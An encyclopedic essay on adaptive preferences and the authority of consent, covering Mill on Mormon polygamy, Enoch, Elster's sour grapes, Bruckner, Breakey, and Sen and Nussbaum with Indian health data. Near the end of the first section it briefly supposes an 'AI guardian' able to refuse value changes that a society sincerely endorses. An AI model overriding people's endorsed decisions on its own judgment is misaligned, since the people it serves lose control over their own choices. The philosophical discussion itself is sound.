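# Adaptive preferences, false consciousness and the authority of expressed consent

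## Why might a person's consent not settle the matter?

People sometimes consent to arrangements that harm them, and some sincerely say they approve. A wife may accept a marriage that gives her few rights, or a worker may defend an economic order that keeps him poor. Philosophers and social theorists disagree about how much weight to give such consent. Doubts about it come partly from work on adaptive preferences, which people form or change because an option is, or seems, unavailable. They also come from the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which refers to beliefs or values that lead people to accept their own domination and that they hold because of that domination. Feminist philosophers have drawn on both ideas.

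Expressed consent is what a person says or does to permit or accept something, before any inquiry into how they came to accept it. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference or value they hold. Someone can consent to a thing, such as dental surgery, without endorsing it.

### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), gave examples that later writers repeat: consent distinguishes a gift from a theft, a dinner party from a trespass, a Sunday drive from a kidnapping, and lovemaking from rape. The physical actions in each pair can be much alike, but in the consensual case a person has released another from a duty. Consent, like promising, is what philosophers call a normative power, an ability to change duties and permissions by deciding to.

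Autonomy, the value of running one's own life, is the usual explanation of why people should have the power to change others' obligations by consenting. David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that nobody could live an autonomous life without the power to consent. If a woman's consent made no difference to who was allowed to have sex with her, she would not be running that part of her life, and if it made no difference to who was allowed to use her belongings, she would not really own them. Larry Alexander, in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* (1996), likewise holds that a person who cannot change others' obligations by consenting is not fully autonomous.

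Enoch divides autonomy into two values. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word on matters that concern oneself. The two usually go together, but if friends throw away the cigarettes of a smoker who badly wants to quit, they bring her life closer to her own commitments while denying her the last word.

Autonomy does not explain everything about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, so it hardly counts as an autonomous decision, yet medical practice still forbids doctors to restrain him and operate. Perhaps this is because operating would damage trust in medicine, violate his bodily integrity, or override his right to decide the matter,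 well or badly. A patient's refusal can therefore bind other people even when he understands too little to give valid consent.

Simmons (1998) argues in *Forms and conditions* that consent is binding only if its content is acceptable and no one extracted it by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. Most legal systems will not enforce a contract to become a slave, however willingly someone signs it. Elise Woodard goes further in *Bad Sex and Consent*, arguing that a wide range of consensual sex harms or wrongs someone, including cases where nothing in the background spoils the consent. So whether someone consented can be partly a moral question, even when it looks like a factual one. A University of Oxford (2026) podcast with the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan makes this point about rape trials, where the answer may depend on what valid consent requires.

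### Mill on Mormon polygamy

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended the principle that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others but not for the adult's own good. One of his hard cases was polygamy in the Mormon settlements of Utah. The Mormon church had publicly acknowledged the practice in 1852, and one writer of the day was proposing a "civilizade" to end it.

Mill loathed Mormon polygamy. He called it a "riveting of the chains of one half of the community" and a direct breach of the principle of liberty. He still would have left the Mormons alone, partly because the relation was "as much voluntary on the part of the women concerned" as any other form of marriage.

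On a simple reading, which Enoch adopts at first, Mill lets the women's consent end the discussion. Enoch calls the passage a disturbing and rare failure because Mill does not ask under what conditions the women consented or what had shaped their wills. Enoch is criticizing Mill's reasoning, and he leaves open whether a state should intervene.

Enoch also offers more charitable readings of Mill in a footnote. On one reading, Mill's comparison with ordinary marriage is meant as a criticism of ordinary marriage. If custom everywhere teaches women to think marriage "the one thing needful", as Mill says, an English wife's consent may be no better than a Mormon wife's. On another reading, Mill is observing that becoming one of several wives may be the best choice a particular woman has, however unjust the background.

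The text also supports a reading in which Mill can grant that custom has distorted the women's preferences and still deny that strangers thousands of miles away may correct them. He attaches conditions that would be unnecessary if consent alone decided the case, and they concern who may use force against whom. The Mormons must commit no aggression and must let the dissatisfied leave, the sufferers must not have called for outside help, and opponents may send missionaries but not soldiers. Earlier in the chapter, Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that the public is likely to interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. This reading seems to fit the passage best, since he mentions the custom in the same sentence where he calls the marriages voluntary.

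Mill is still open to criticism. In *Autonomy, Tradition, and the Enforcement of Morality*, Wendy Donner points out that he criticises his own society for pressuring people to live in the same few ways, yet sees nothing strange in a community whose young women all seem to accept the same disturbing kind of marriage. She thinks this lapse is out of character and that his own theory of self-development can correct it. Mill also relies on the freedom to leave, but that freedom does little for a woman whose upbringing has taught her not to want to leave.

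Ten years later, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill considered the objection that men's rule over women is not a rule of force, since women accept it. He replied that a great many did not. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and a wife who complained of ill-treatment risked more of it. He argued that other women accepted men's rule because men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and so had used the whole of education to teach girls that submission was the ideal of their character. Defenders of men's rule were therefore citing consent that the rule itself had produced.

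The question soon became practical in Utah, where between five and six thousand women met in Salt Lake City in January 1870 to protest against a bill in Congress aimed at plural marriage. The Church Historian's Press' edition of *Minutes of “Great Indignation Meeting,” January 13, 1870* notes that speakers said they had become plural wives by their own choice. One told the crowd that the bill would take away women's privilege of selecting their husbands. A newspaper estimated that 25,000 women had joined such meetings across the territory by March.

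In February 1870, Utah's legislature gave women the vote. *Women's Suffrage in Utah* (White, 1994) recounts that opponents of polygamy in the East had wanted this because they were convinced the women would use the vote to end plural marriage, but the women didn't. In 1886 the physician Ellis Shipp responded to the accusation that Mormon women were downtrodden by saying, "We deny the charge!" The next year, Congress took the vote from every woman in Utah, whether or not she lived in a plural marriage (Susan Ware, *Sister-Wives and Suffragists*). According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, Congress argued that women in plural marriages could not vote independently.

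The meetings are good evidence that many of these women meant what they said, but weaker evidence of what the women who stayed at home thought, since church leaders welcomed the protests and a dissenter had little to gain by speaking. Even sincere approval does not answer Mill's point, made in 1869, that an arrangement can train people to approve of it. But Congress's argument was also flawed, because once legislators had decided that a plural wife's vote was not really hers, no vote she cast could count as evidence against their view.

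### Four defects

Arguments about consent often run together four different defects. They call for different responses, so it is worth taking them one at a time.

The plainest reason is that the person may have consented under threat. If a robber demands a wallet and the victim hands it over, even with a show of eagerness, the robber gains no right to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take coercion to be a threat to make a person seriously worse off, if she refuses, than she is now or ought to be.

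Consent can also rest on a false belief. Suppose a surgeon lies to a patient about what an operation will do, and the patient agrees to it. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum note that most people accept that lies can invalidate consent. Honest mistakes are harder to judge, because the patient's understanding may be just as poor even though nobody has wronged him.

A person may also consent to something only because the other options are worse. A poor man, for example, might join an unpleasant and risky drug trial because it is his only way to get a drug that will save his life. Some writers call his consent involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him with a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with dreadful side effects. She has no decent alternative either, yet nobody thinks it wrong to treat her. Some might reply that his predicament comes from injustice and hers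 from nature. Against this, the entry cites the 2010 Haiti earthquake, where doctors could rightly amputate limbs to save consenting victims, even when builders' neglect of safety rules had contributed to the injuries.

Enoch instead argues that consent is usually contrastive, meaning that a person agrees to one thing rather than another. The man in the trial agrees to take part rather than die. He has not consented to having only those two choices, and his consent to the trial does not justify the conduct of whoever left him with them. Taking the trial away would still make him worse off.

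The remaining defect lies in the preference itself. Enoch describes a young woman in a very conservative society where women commonly go short of food so that their husbands and sons can have more than enough. She does the same. Nobody threatens her, and she knows what hunger does to the body. She prefers that the men eat well, and on reflection she approves of this preference. But the customs she lives under may have given her both the preference and her approval of it.

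We can test each person's consent by giving them all the relevant facts and asking whether they endorse what they agreed to. The robber's victim already knows the facts and, once the robber has gone, will say he wanted to keep his money. The patient loses his false belief, and if he still wants the operation, his consent is now sound. The man in the trial still chooses the trial but says he would rather have had the drug without it. Only the woman who goes hungry passes both parts of the test. More information doesn't change her preference, because ignorance was not the problem, and her endorsement can't validate the preference if the same upbringing produced both.

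That means the two ordinary checks will not detect a defect in her consent if there is one. It does not prove that her consent is defective, because everyone's preferences have causes, and a woman might go hungry for her husband out of love even where no custom required it.

In real cases, a person's reasons for consenting are rarely clear. A Mormon wife in 1870 might have accepted plural marriage because she feared her family's anger or held false beliefs about life outside Utah. She might also have judged it the best life open to her. Ware reports that its defenders praised it for guaranteeing every woman the chance of a husband, a secure home and a respectable position, which is a sensible argument where a woman could hardly have those things unmarried. Or she might have preferred plural marriage to any alternative, including ones her community did not offer. An outsider would struggle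 to tell which of these was true, and Enoch adds that finding out might take an unacceptably intrusive inquiry.

### Preferences, welfare and autonomy

A preference here means a ranking of one option above another, so a description of a preference should name both. We learn little from hearing that a woman prefers to be a third wife until we know whether she prefers it to being single in the same town or to an equal marriage somewhere else.

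Many economists and some philosophers use preferences to measure well-being. On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's life goes better the more they get of what they prefer. The main rival views measure well-being by pleasant experience or by a list of things, such as health and friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want them. The preference-satisfaction view is attractive in that it lets people decide what counts as a good life for them, but it also implies that the woman who goes hungry gains, at least in one respect, each time she gives up a meal.

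Enoch doubts that it helps preference-based theories of well-being to discount preferences with a bad history. If preferences are like itches, their history is irrelevant, since an itch gives a reason to scratch wherever it came from. If preferences are instead responses to what is worth wanting, their history may matter, but the theory then relies on objective values and loses much of its advantage over an objective-list theory.

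Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. Enoch regards it as always being, at first sight, an attack on sovereignty, even when it brings someone's life closer to her own commitments. Doubts about consent encourage paternalism, because overriding a choice that is not really a person's own may seem to take nothing from her.

Whether a person's choice is her own depends on the account of autonomy. On a procedural account, the test is how a preference was formed or how the person holds it, without judging its content or using moral premises. Such an account might require that she endorse the preference and that nobody has manipulated her. A substantive account uses moral premises about the content of a preference or the conditions that shaped it. Enoch's proposal is substantive because it counts injustice in a preference's history against that preference.

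Procedural accounts do not require a judge to take sides on how people should live, but those that rely on endorsement seem to imply that the woman who goes hungry is fully autonomous. A substantive account can explain what is wrong in her case, but it relies on a moral judgment that she and her neighbours may reject, for example that their way of raising girls is unjust.

The rest of the subject concerns two questions: when is endorsed consent defective, and what follows if it is? Answering the first does not settle the second. A surgeon must still respect a patient's mistaken refusal, and Mill thought plural marriage was a form of bondage but that outsiders had no right to end it by force. Both questions would arise for an AI guardian, a system charged with protecting the procedure by which a society revises its values and able to stop a revision from taking effect. It would face the first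 whenever people sincerely endorsed a lasting change in their values that their circumstances had helped to produce. If it judged the endorsement defective, it would face the second, because it would still need a right to refuse the change.

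## What is a sour-grapes preference?

In an old fable, a hungry fox finds that he cannot reach some grapes and walks away saying they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), a slightly different version of which became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). Later writers have extended the term, and many are now mainly concerned with oppression, but they still start from Elster.

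Elster thinks of adaptation as something that happens to a person. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and people can escape the tension by ceasing to want them. They can do this without deciding to or noticing that they have. Elster says the process works "behind my back" and attributes it to a drive. He compares it to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. Elster thinks people resign themselves because frustration hurts, and not because their resignation benefits their rulers or anyone else, though it may.

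The fable is a slightly awkward illustration, because the fox is also wrong about how the grapes taste. Elster separates adaptation, which changes how people value their situation, from wishful thinking and rationalization, which change how they see it. A man who fails to get a promotion is misreading his situation if he says that his superiors fear his ability, but his preferences have adapted if he says that the top job isn't worth having anyway. Enoch thinks the fox can be doing both at once. The fox's new preference rests on a false belief, which he holds without evidence and only because he can't get the grapes.

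### What the fox loses

Elster is criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare, meaning the satisfaction of people's wants. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, this kind of utilitarian sees no loss of welfare, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour and so doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he was sure he would never get them. Since his exclusion produced this preference, it is hard to use the preference to justify excluding him.

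To see how the problem arises, suppose a farmer fences off a vine whose grapes a fox has been eating. The fox can still get raspberries and strawberries. The table gives invented scores for how much he values each fruit before the fence goes up and after two different changes in his preferences.

| | Before the fence | After he turns against grapes | After he learns to love raspberries |
|---|---|---|---|
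| Grapes | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Raspberries | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Strawberries | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss from the fence, on these scores | 4 | 0 | 0 |

By his original scores, the fence leaves the fox 4 points worse off, because he has to eat raspberries instead of grapes. If an economist measures the loss after the fox has turned against grapes, she will find none, even though his diet is the same in both calculations, because he would now choose raspberries with or without the fence.

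The farmer can then fence off the raspberries too. Measured immediately, the fox's loss is another 2 points. But if the economist waits again, and the fox comes to rate raspberries at only 2, the measured loss is zero. The economist has then recorded both policies as harmless, although the fox has gone from 10 to 4 by his original scores. Experiments on rationalization can test how often real people adapt this readily.

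One remedy is to compare how satisfied the fox is now with how satisfied he used to be. This requires cardinal utility, which measures how strongly someone wants a thing in amounts that can be added and compared. A cardinal utilitarian can see that the fox's satisfaction has fallen, say from 10 to 6. Ordinal utility records only the ranking, so an ordinal utilitarian, as the economist Kenneth Arrow called himself, sees a fox who used to get his favourite fruit and still does. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) aims the fable at ordinal utilitarians in particular.

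The remedy doesn't help with the last column, where the fox enjoys raspberries as much as he ever enjoyed grapes. It is much less obvious here whether the fence has made him worse off. Elster's answer depends on how the fox came to love raspberries.

### The Industrial Revolution

Elster tests cardinal utilitarianism on a larger case, the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Historians have long debated whether it made people better or worse off between 1750 and 1850, rightly looking at wages, illness, deaths and employment. Elster adds that people's wants may have changed. If their wants rose faster than their means of satisfying them, they could have become less satisfied even as they grew richer.

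Elster imagines three states of society. In *x* there is no industry, *y* is the industrial society that replaced it, and *z* is a society where industry brings more benefits, or brings them to more people. Before industrialisation, people's wants make *x* the best choice. Afterwards they prefer *z* to *y* and *y* to *x*, but they are less satisfied in *y* than they were in *x*, because they now want *z* and can't have it. With their old wants they might score *x*, *y* and *z* at 8, 5 and 6, and with their new wants at 3, 6 and 9. Moving from *x* to *y* has taken them from 8 to 6, but going back would leave them at 3. Elster has them say "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", and add that they would now be miserable without those things.

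An ordinal utilitarian cannot recommend either option, because *x* ranks higher on the old preferences and *y* on the new ones. A cardinal utilitarian has to favour *x*, since 8 is more than 6. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks the change released people from adaptive preferences, and he does not believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He says that we do not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting. He agrees with Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

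Elster assumes that the frustration came from new wants, but admits that it might have come from inflated hopes instead. People may expect no one to rise in the world when hardly anyone does, then all expect to be next once some people have. A utilitarian could then refuse to count frustration that rests on irrational beliefs, and approve of the Industrial Revolution after all. Elster replies that a moral theory shouldn't depend on facts of this kind, and that even a realistic hope of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied. He is not fully confident of either reply and says his argument has a gap.

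Elster infers that people have stopped adapting when the thing they want most is now out of reach. But some people want things because they can't have them, like a man who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive and doesn't regard them as autonomous. So the workers' discontent is good evidence that they had not resigned themselves to industrial life, but weaker evidence that their new wants were their own. Elster accepts that the pursuit of goods eventually becomes an addiction, but denies that it had become one in the early stages of industry.

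### Telling adaptation from other changes

Elster objects to only some of the ways people's preferences change. In an example he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city, where the pay is better. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may only have got used to it, which Elster counts as adaptation. One way to find out is to send him back to the farm. If he learned something, he will probably still prefer the city. If his old preference returns, each preference was only a result of where he was living.

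Elster recognises exceptions to this test. Addictions can be irreversible although they teach the addict nothing about the alternatives, and people can lose preferences that they formed by learning. He still thinks that reversibility is the most useful sign in cases like the labourer's. It also explains why a utilitarian can welcome learning, since someone who has tried both lives is a better judge of them. A policy might therefore let people experiment before they commit themselves. However, Elster thinks that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have less character, even though their choices would be better informed.

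Precommitment, where a person deliberately gives up options, can look like adaptation from the outside. Some couples marry partly because they want to stay together and marriage makes it harder to leave on a whim. In adaptation, the restriction comes first and produces the want. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a couple may end up wanting to stay only because leaving has become so difficult. Elster makes a similar point about submission to rulers, arguing that even if oppressed people invent a justification for their oppression, it does not follow that they created the oppression.

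Adaptation is hardest to distinguish from character planning, Elster's name for deliberately shaping one's own wants to fit what is possible. A character planner notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want different things, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. He acts on a desire about his own desires. Elster thinks adaptation usually makes people run down what they have lost, while planners try to see more good in what they have. In a disappointing marriage, a man who adapts might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, while a planner might try to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Adaptation also tends to leave people meeker than their circumstances require, like the fox in the table who puts grapes below even strawberries.

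These are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general we have to look at how the want formed. Since we can rarely do that, he tentatively offers a condition that we can check from rankings alone. When the available options change, a strict preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference should reverse. He imagines someone who would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, the same person comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. His preference for being free over being a guard has reversed, so he fails the test. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still thought both better than being a guard, Elster would credit him with a truly Stoic self-mastery. The fox also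 fails if he turns against grapes, but he passes if he comes to like raspberries exactly as much as grapes.

Elster has another test that applies to the Mormon wives. If a woman wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. So if a wife could leave, as Mill required, and knew it, her wish to stay was not an adaptation to being trapped. But Elster adds that other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" may still have produced the want, so the test does not rule out that her upbringing distorted it.

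Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never finds a principled difference between adaptation and character planning. Planning has causes too, so the two can't be distinguished by calling adaptation a causal process, as Elster does. People also come to want food and sleep without consciously deciding to, and nobody thinks those wants are suspect, so Elster's emphasis on adaptation being unconscious doesn't help. Saying that planners act on desires about their desires doesn't help either. Colburn borrows a case from Marilyn Friedman about a wife who wants to be perfectly obedient and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A higher desire has shaped a lower one, yet she hardly seems to be in charge of her life.

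Colburn proposes that a preference is suspect when the person is necessarily unaware of its explanation. This fits the fox well, since he could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Elster, by contrast, admits that he cannot say what makes a want autonomous, and in 1986 he settles for an analogy, that autonomy is to desires what good judgment is to beliefs. He also lists influences that damage autonomy, including adaptation, conformity and an obsession with novelty.

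### A preference over what?

Enoch complains that writers on adaptive preferences often forget to say what alternative the person is comparing the preferred thing with. He imagines a teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy. She would most like to compose great music, then to do philosophy, then law. In time she realises that she isn't nearly talented enough to be a composer, so she becomes a philosopher.

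Her preference for philosophy is not adaptive. She always preferred philosophy to law, and finding out about her musical talent has not changed that. She has lost her first choice and sensibly taken her second. Her preference would become adaptive only if she came to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer. Elster's condition on rankings would also pick out this change, because it reverses a strict preference. Similarly, a fox who can't get the grapes and eats something duller has not adapted if he still admits that the grapes were sweet.

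If the teenager learns that composers lead lonely and precarious lives, she may lose interest for the ordinary reason that the career is worse than she thought. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, makes the same point about a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. If he prefers a relationship with a woman and a place in the community to a relationship with a man and expulsion, he is choosing between two packages, and his preference is not adaptive. It is adaptive only if he comes to prefer relationships with women in themselves because the community has put relationships with men out of his reach.

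Enoch does find something irrational in a truly adaptive preference. Normally, people have reason to change a preference when they learn something about the options. The would-be composer has learned nothing new about how good a life in music would be. She has changed her mind because continuing to want it would make her unhappy. Enoch compares her to someone who accepts money to believe that the number of stars is even. The money may be a good reason to adopt the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the number is even. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons are always of the wrong kind, so Enoch claims only that they often are. He also thinks that a preference can be irrational in this way and still be the person's own.

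### The case for adapting

Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends people who respond similarly, because he thinks many of the adaptive preferences that others dismiss as irrational are rational and worth pursuing. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), explains that Bruckner judges a preference by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she acquired it without thinking. The would-be composer's love of philosophy passes this test if, on reflection, she identifies with it and with her reasons for it.

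Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis as a child. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and she loves the game. Forbidding her to play would do her real harm, so a preference can matter a good deal even when it came from mistreatment.

Breakey's own defence draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, the main ethical schools of the Hellenistic period. Both held that happiness depends largely on having one's desires satisfied, and that it is therefore unwise to keep desires one can't satisfy. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, a person stops wanting something because, in her situation, wanting it makes her unhappy. Unlike the fox, she does not conclude that the thing is bad. She also differs from someone who stops acting on a desire because nothing she does seems to help, since that person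 still has the desire.

Breakey argues that hopeless desires bring disappointment and anxiety, and compete with desires that one could satisfy. They also give other people power over us. The Stoic Epictetus warned that whoever can grant or withhold what you want is your master. Breakey therefore thinks that adapting can make people more autonomous, and that Elster is too strict in reserving this benefit for deliberate planners. Someone who burns old photographs or tells himself to grow up is shaping his own desires, even though he isn't following anything like a Stoic regimen.

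Breakey accepts that people can adapt badly. Epictetus described girls who, from the age of fourteen, found that men valued them only for pleasure and so put all their hopes in their looks. Breakey suggests that they did not know what other kinds of happiness were open to them or how briefly this one would last. If they had known, they would not have endorsed the preference, so it would fail Bruckner's test.

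Elster can agree with much of this. He never objected to the Stoics, and he says that people who consciously shape themselves to want only what they can get may be free. Richard Holton writes in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that "the fox is no Buddhist". The remaining dispute is about the many people in between, who adapt without quite meaning to.

Elster can object to Bruckner's test that the person endorsing the preference has already adapted. The prisoner who now wants to be a guard might well endorse that desire if we asked him inside the camp, because the camp could have changed his standards along with his wants. The test's result also depends heavily on how searching the reflection has to be. Almost any preference would survive casual reflection, and Bruckner himself thinks that requiring full information about every alternative would be asking too much. Elster's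 reversibility test helps here, since an endorsement that disappears as soon as the lost option returns was probably part of the adaptation. This disagreement belongs to a wider dispute about whether endorsement can ever make a preference one's own.

Elster also has an answer based on happiness. People adapt to the options they think they have, and he suspects that people in rigid societies think they have even fewer options than they do. They then stop wanting things they could have had, which a Stoic who wanted to be happy would regret as much as anyone.

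Elster's best reply draws on something that Breakey concedes. Breakey holds that an adapted preference is a good reason for a person to give or withhold consent to what happens to her, but a poor reason for distributing opportunities to others. A woman in an illiberal society may sensibly have stopped wanting a career. Her preference deserves respect when she decides how to live, but it doesn't show that her daughters should have no careers. Elster originally asked whether such preferences can justify a social arrangement, and on that question his answer and Breakey's are similar.

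Elster's theory deals less well with the would-be composer. She can't have her first choice back, so nobody can find out whether her old preference would return if she could. If she has come to prefer philosophy to music, his condition on rankings counts against her for the rest of her life, however carefully she has thought about it. That seems too harsh on someone who has got over a disappointment that was nobody's fault.

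## Why do Sen and Nussbaum refuse to judge a life by satisfied wants?

The economist Amartya Sen raised a more practical version of Elster's problem. Governments and aid agencies have to find out who is badly off, and if they go by how satisfied people are, they will overlook those who have learned to be satisfied with very little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees, and she and Sen developed an alternative, the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

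### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who fasts and someone who starves are both undernourished, but the one who fasts could eat. Sen thinks this difference matters, and anyone who looked only at their diets would miss it.

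In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should equalise. Utility was one candidate. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed another, primary goods, meaning all-purpose means such as income and rights. Sen objected that people need different amounts of goods to do the same things. For example, a man who can't walk needs more money than his neighbour to get to work. Sen proposed equalising basic capabilities instead.

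Sen later formalized the idea in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Suppose a woman has goods *x*, such as a sack of rice, with characteristics *c*(*x*), such as calories. How well the rice nourishes her depends partly on her body, because a pregnant woman or one with parasites needs more. If *f* is her way of turning characteristics into functionings, she achieves *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)), and her happiness is *u* = *h*(*b*). Her capability set contains every *b* she could achieve, given the goods she can get and the ways she can use them. When she adapts to a poor diet, *h* changes so that she gets more happiness from the same functionings, but her capability set does not grow.

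### Sen's argument against utility

Sen (1987) points out in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or convinced that the established order is legitimate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in "small mercies" and to want only what seems feasible, because this spares them disappointment. Unlike Elster's argument, this one applies equally well if people lower their hopes on purpose.

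People who have lowered their hopes may say they are fairly happy and have most of what they want. A measure based on happiness or satisfied wants will record little deprivation. But these people are still hungry, ill or overworked, so Sen concludes that the measure is flawed.

This is a good reason to reject utility as a measure, but Sen needs a further step to reach capabilities. An official could respond by measuring functionings directly, for example by weighing children and counting deaths. Sen himself recommends concentrating on things like longevity, nutrition and education in poor countries. The example of fasting provides the further step, because it shows that opportunities matter too. Sen also admits that capabilities are hard to combine into a single index.

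Some writers on India had argued that the idea of personal welfare did not apply there, because a typical rural woman asked about her own welfare would answer about her family's. Sen replied that such attitudes vary within India and can change quickly when women enter politics or take paid work. He also thought these attitudes helped keep women deprived, because unequal societies often survive by "making allies out of the deprived".

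Sen uses a model of bargaining to explain how this happens. A husband and wife both gain from living together, but they have to divide what they produce. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each person's gain is measured against what they would have if the household broke up. Suppose they have 12 units of food and would each have nothing if they parted. If each cares only about their own food, they take 6 units each, since 6 × 6 is the largest possible product.

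Suppose the wife also counts each unit her husband eats as worth a quarter of a unit to her. The product is then largest when she eats 4 and he eats 8. Her score is 4 + (8 ÷ 4) = 6, the same as if she had an equal share and cared only about herself. An economist who recorded her score would find no loss, although she has a third less to eat. The numbers are invented, but they follow Sen's general rule that someone who attaches less value to her own well-being tends to get a worse deal.

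### The evidence from India

Sen's best-known figures come from a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people about their own health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent health", compared with about one in forty of the widows. The gap was widest for "indifferent health", a category that depends heavily on the respondent's own judgment. Widows were among the poorest people in the region, so Sen doubted that they were really so much healthier.

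The survey supports Sen only if the widows were about as unwell as the widowers, and their answers can't establish that. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* gives some reason to think the groups differ. About 55 per cent of Indian women aged sixty and above are widows, while only about 15 per cent of men are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. Widowers also remarry more often, and if the healthier ones find wives more easily, the men who remain widowers will be sicker. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Some widows may also have known they were unwell and preferred not to tell an interviewer.

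Sen also compares Indian states. Around 1990, people in Kerala could expect to live more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57, yet they reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and had very high death rates. The public health researchers Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen found that Americans reported even higher rates of most illnesses than Keralans. Anyone who went by these reports would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States. Sen's explanation is that most Keralans can read and have good public clinics nearby. Seeing doctors makes them more aware of their ailments and also helps them live longer.

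*Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds that this pattern has persisted across surveys over the years, with reported illness well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar. But some of the extra illness in Kerala is real, because people there live longer, so more of them are old and have chronic disease.

Comparisons between individuals are less favourable to Sen. If disadvantage stops people from noticing illness, the least educated Indians should report the least of it. Subramanian and colleagues, in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested this on national surveys and found that people with no schooling reported more illness than the most educated. But *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites surveys in developing countries in which the rich reported worse health than the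 poor, although poor children were more likely to die. Disadvantaged people may often under-report illness, but not always by enough to appear healthier than everyone else. Their reports are also useful evidence. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a review of earlier research in which self-ratings improved predictions of who would die in the great majority of studies.

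Sen also needs stronger evidence than these figures to show that deprivation shrinks people's wants. In Elster's terms, reports of illness mostly concern how people see their situation, not how they value it. A farmer in Bihar who doesn't know that his cough is tuberculosis still wants to be healthy. The health surveys are good evidence, though, that people can misjudge how they are doing.

Sen has stronger evidence in death statistics, which don't depend on how anyone feels. India in the 1980s had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. Sen calculated that with Africa's ratio India would have had about 30 million more women. Yet researchers who asked rural Indian women about inequality between the sexes usually found little sense of it. Some of these researchers took this as proof that there was no real inequality, which is hard to believe given the death rates.

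### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum argues from individual lives in the article *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) and in a chapter of the same name in her book *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, who lived in Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti thought the abuse painful and bad, but seems to have seen it as part of a woman's lot once she left her own family and depended on a man. She did not see it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

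Jayamma carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala for some forty years. The women there did heavier work than the men for less pay, and the managers never promoted them to the better jobs. Jayamma didn't protest. She thought this was how things were and saw no point in getting upset about something she couldn't change.

Nussbaum also describes badly malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water but expressed little discontent until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their lives. Afterwards they were much less satisfied, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. If satisfaction were the only measure, this change would be a loss, as it would be for Elster's industrial workers.

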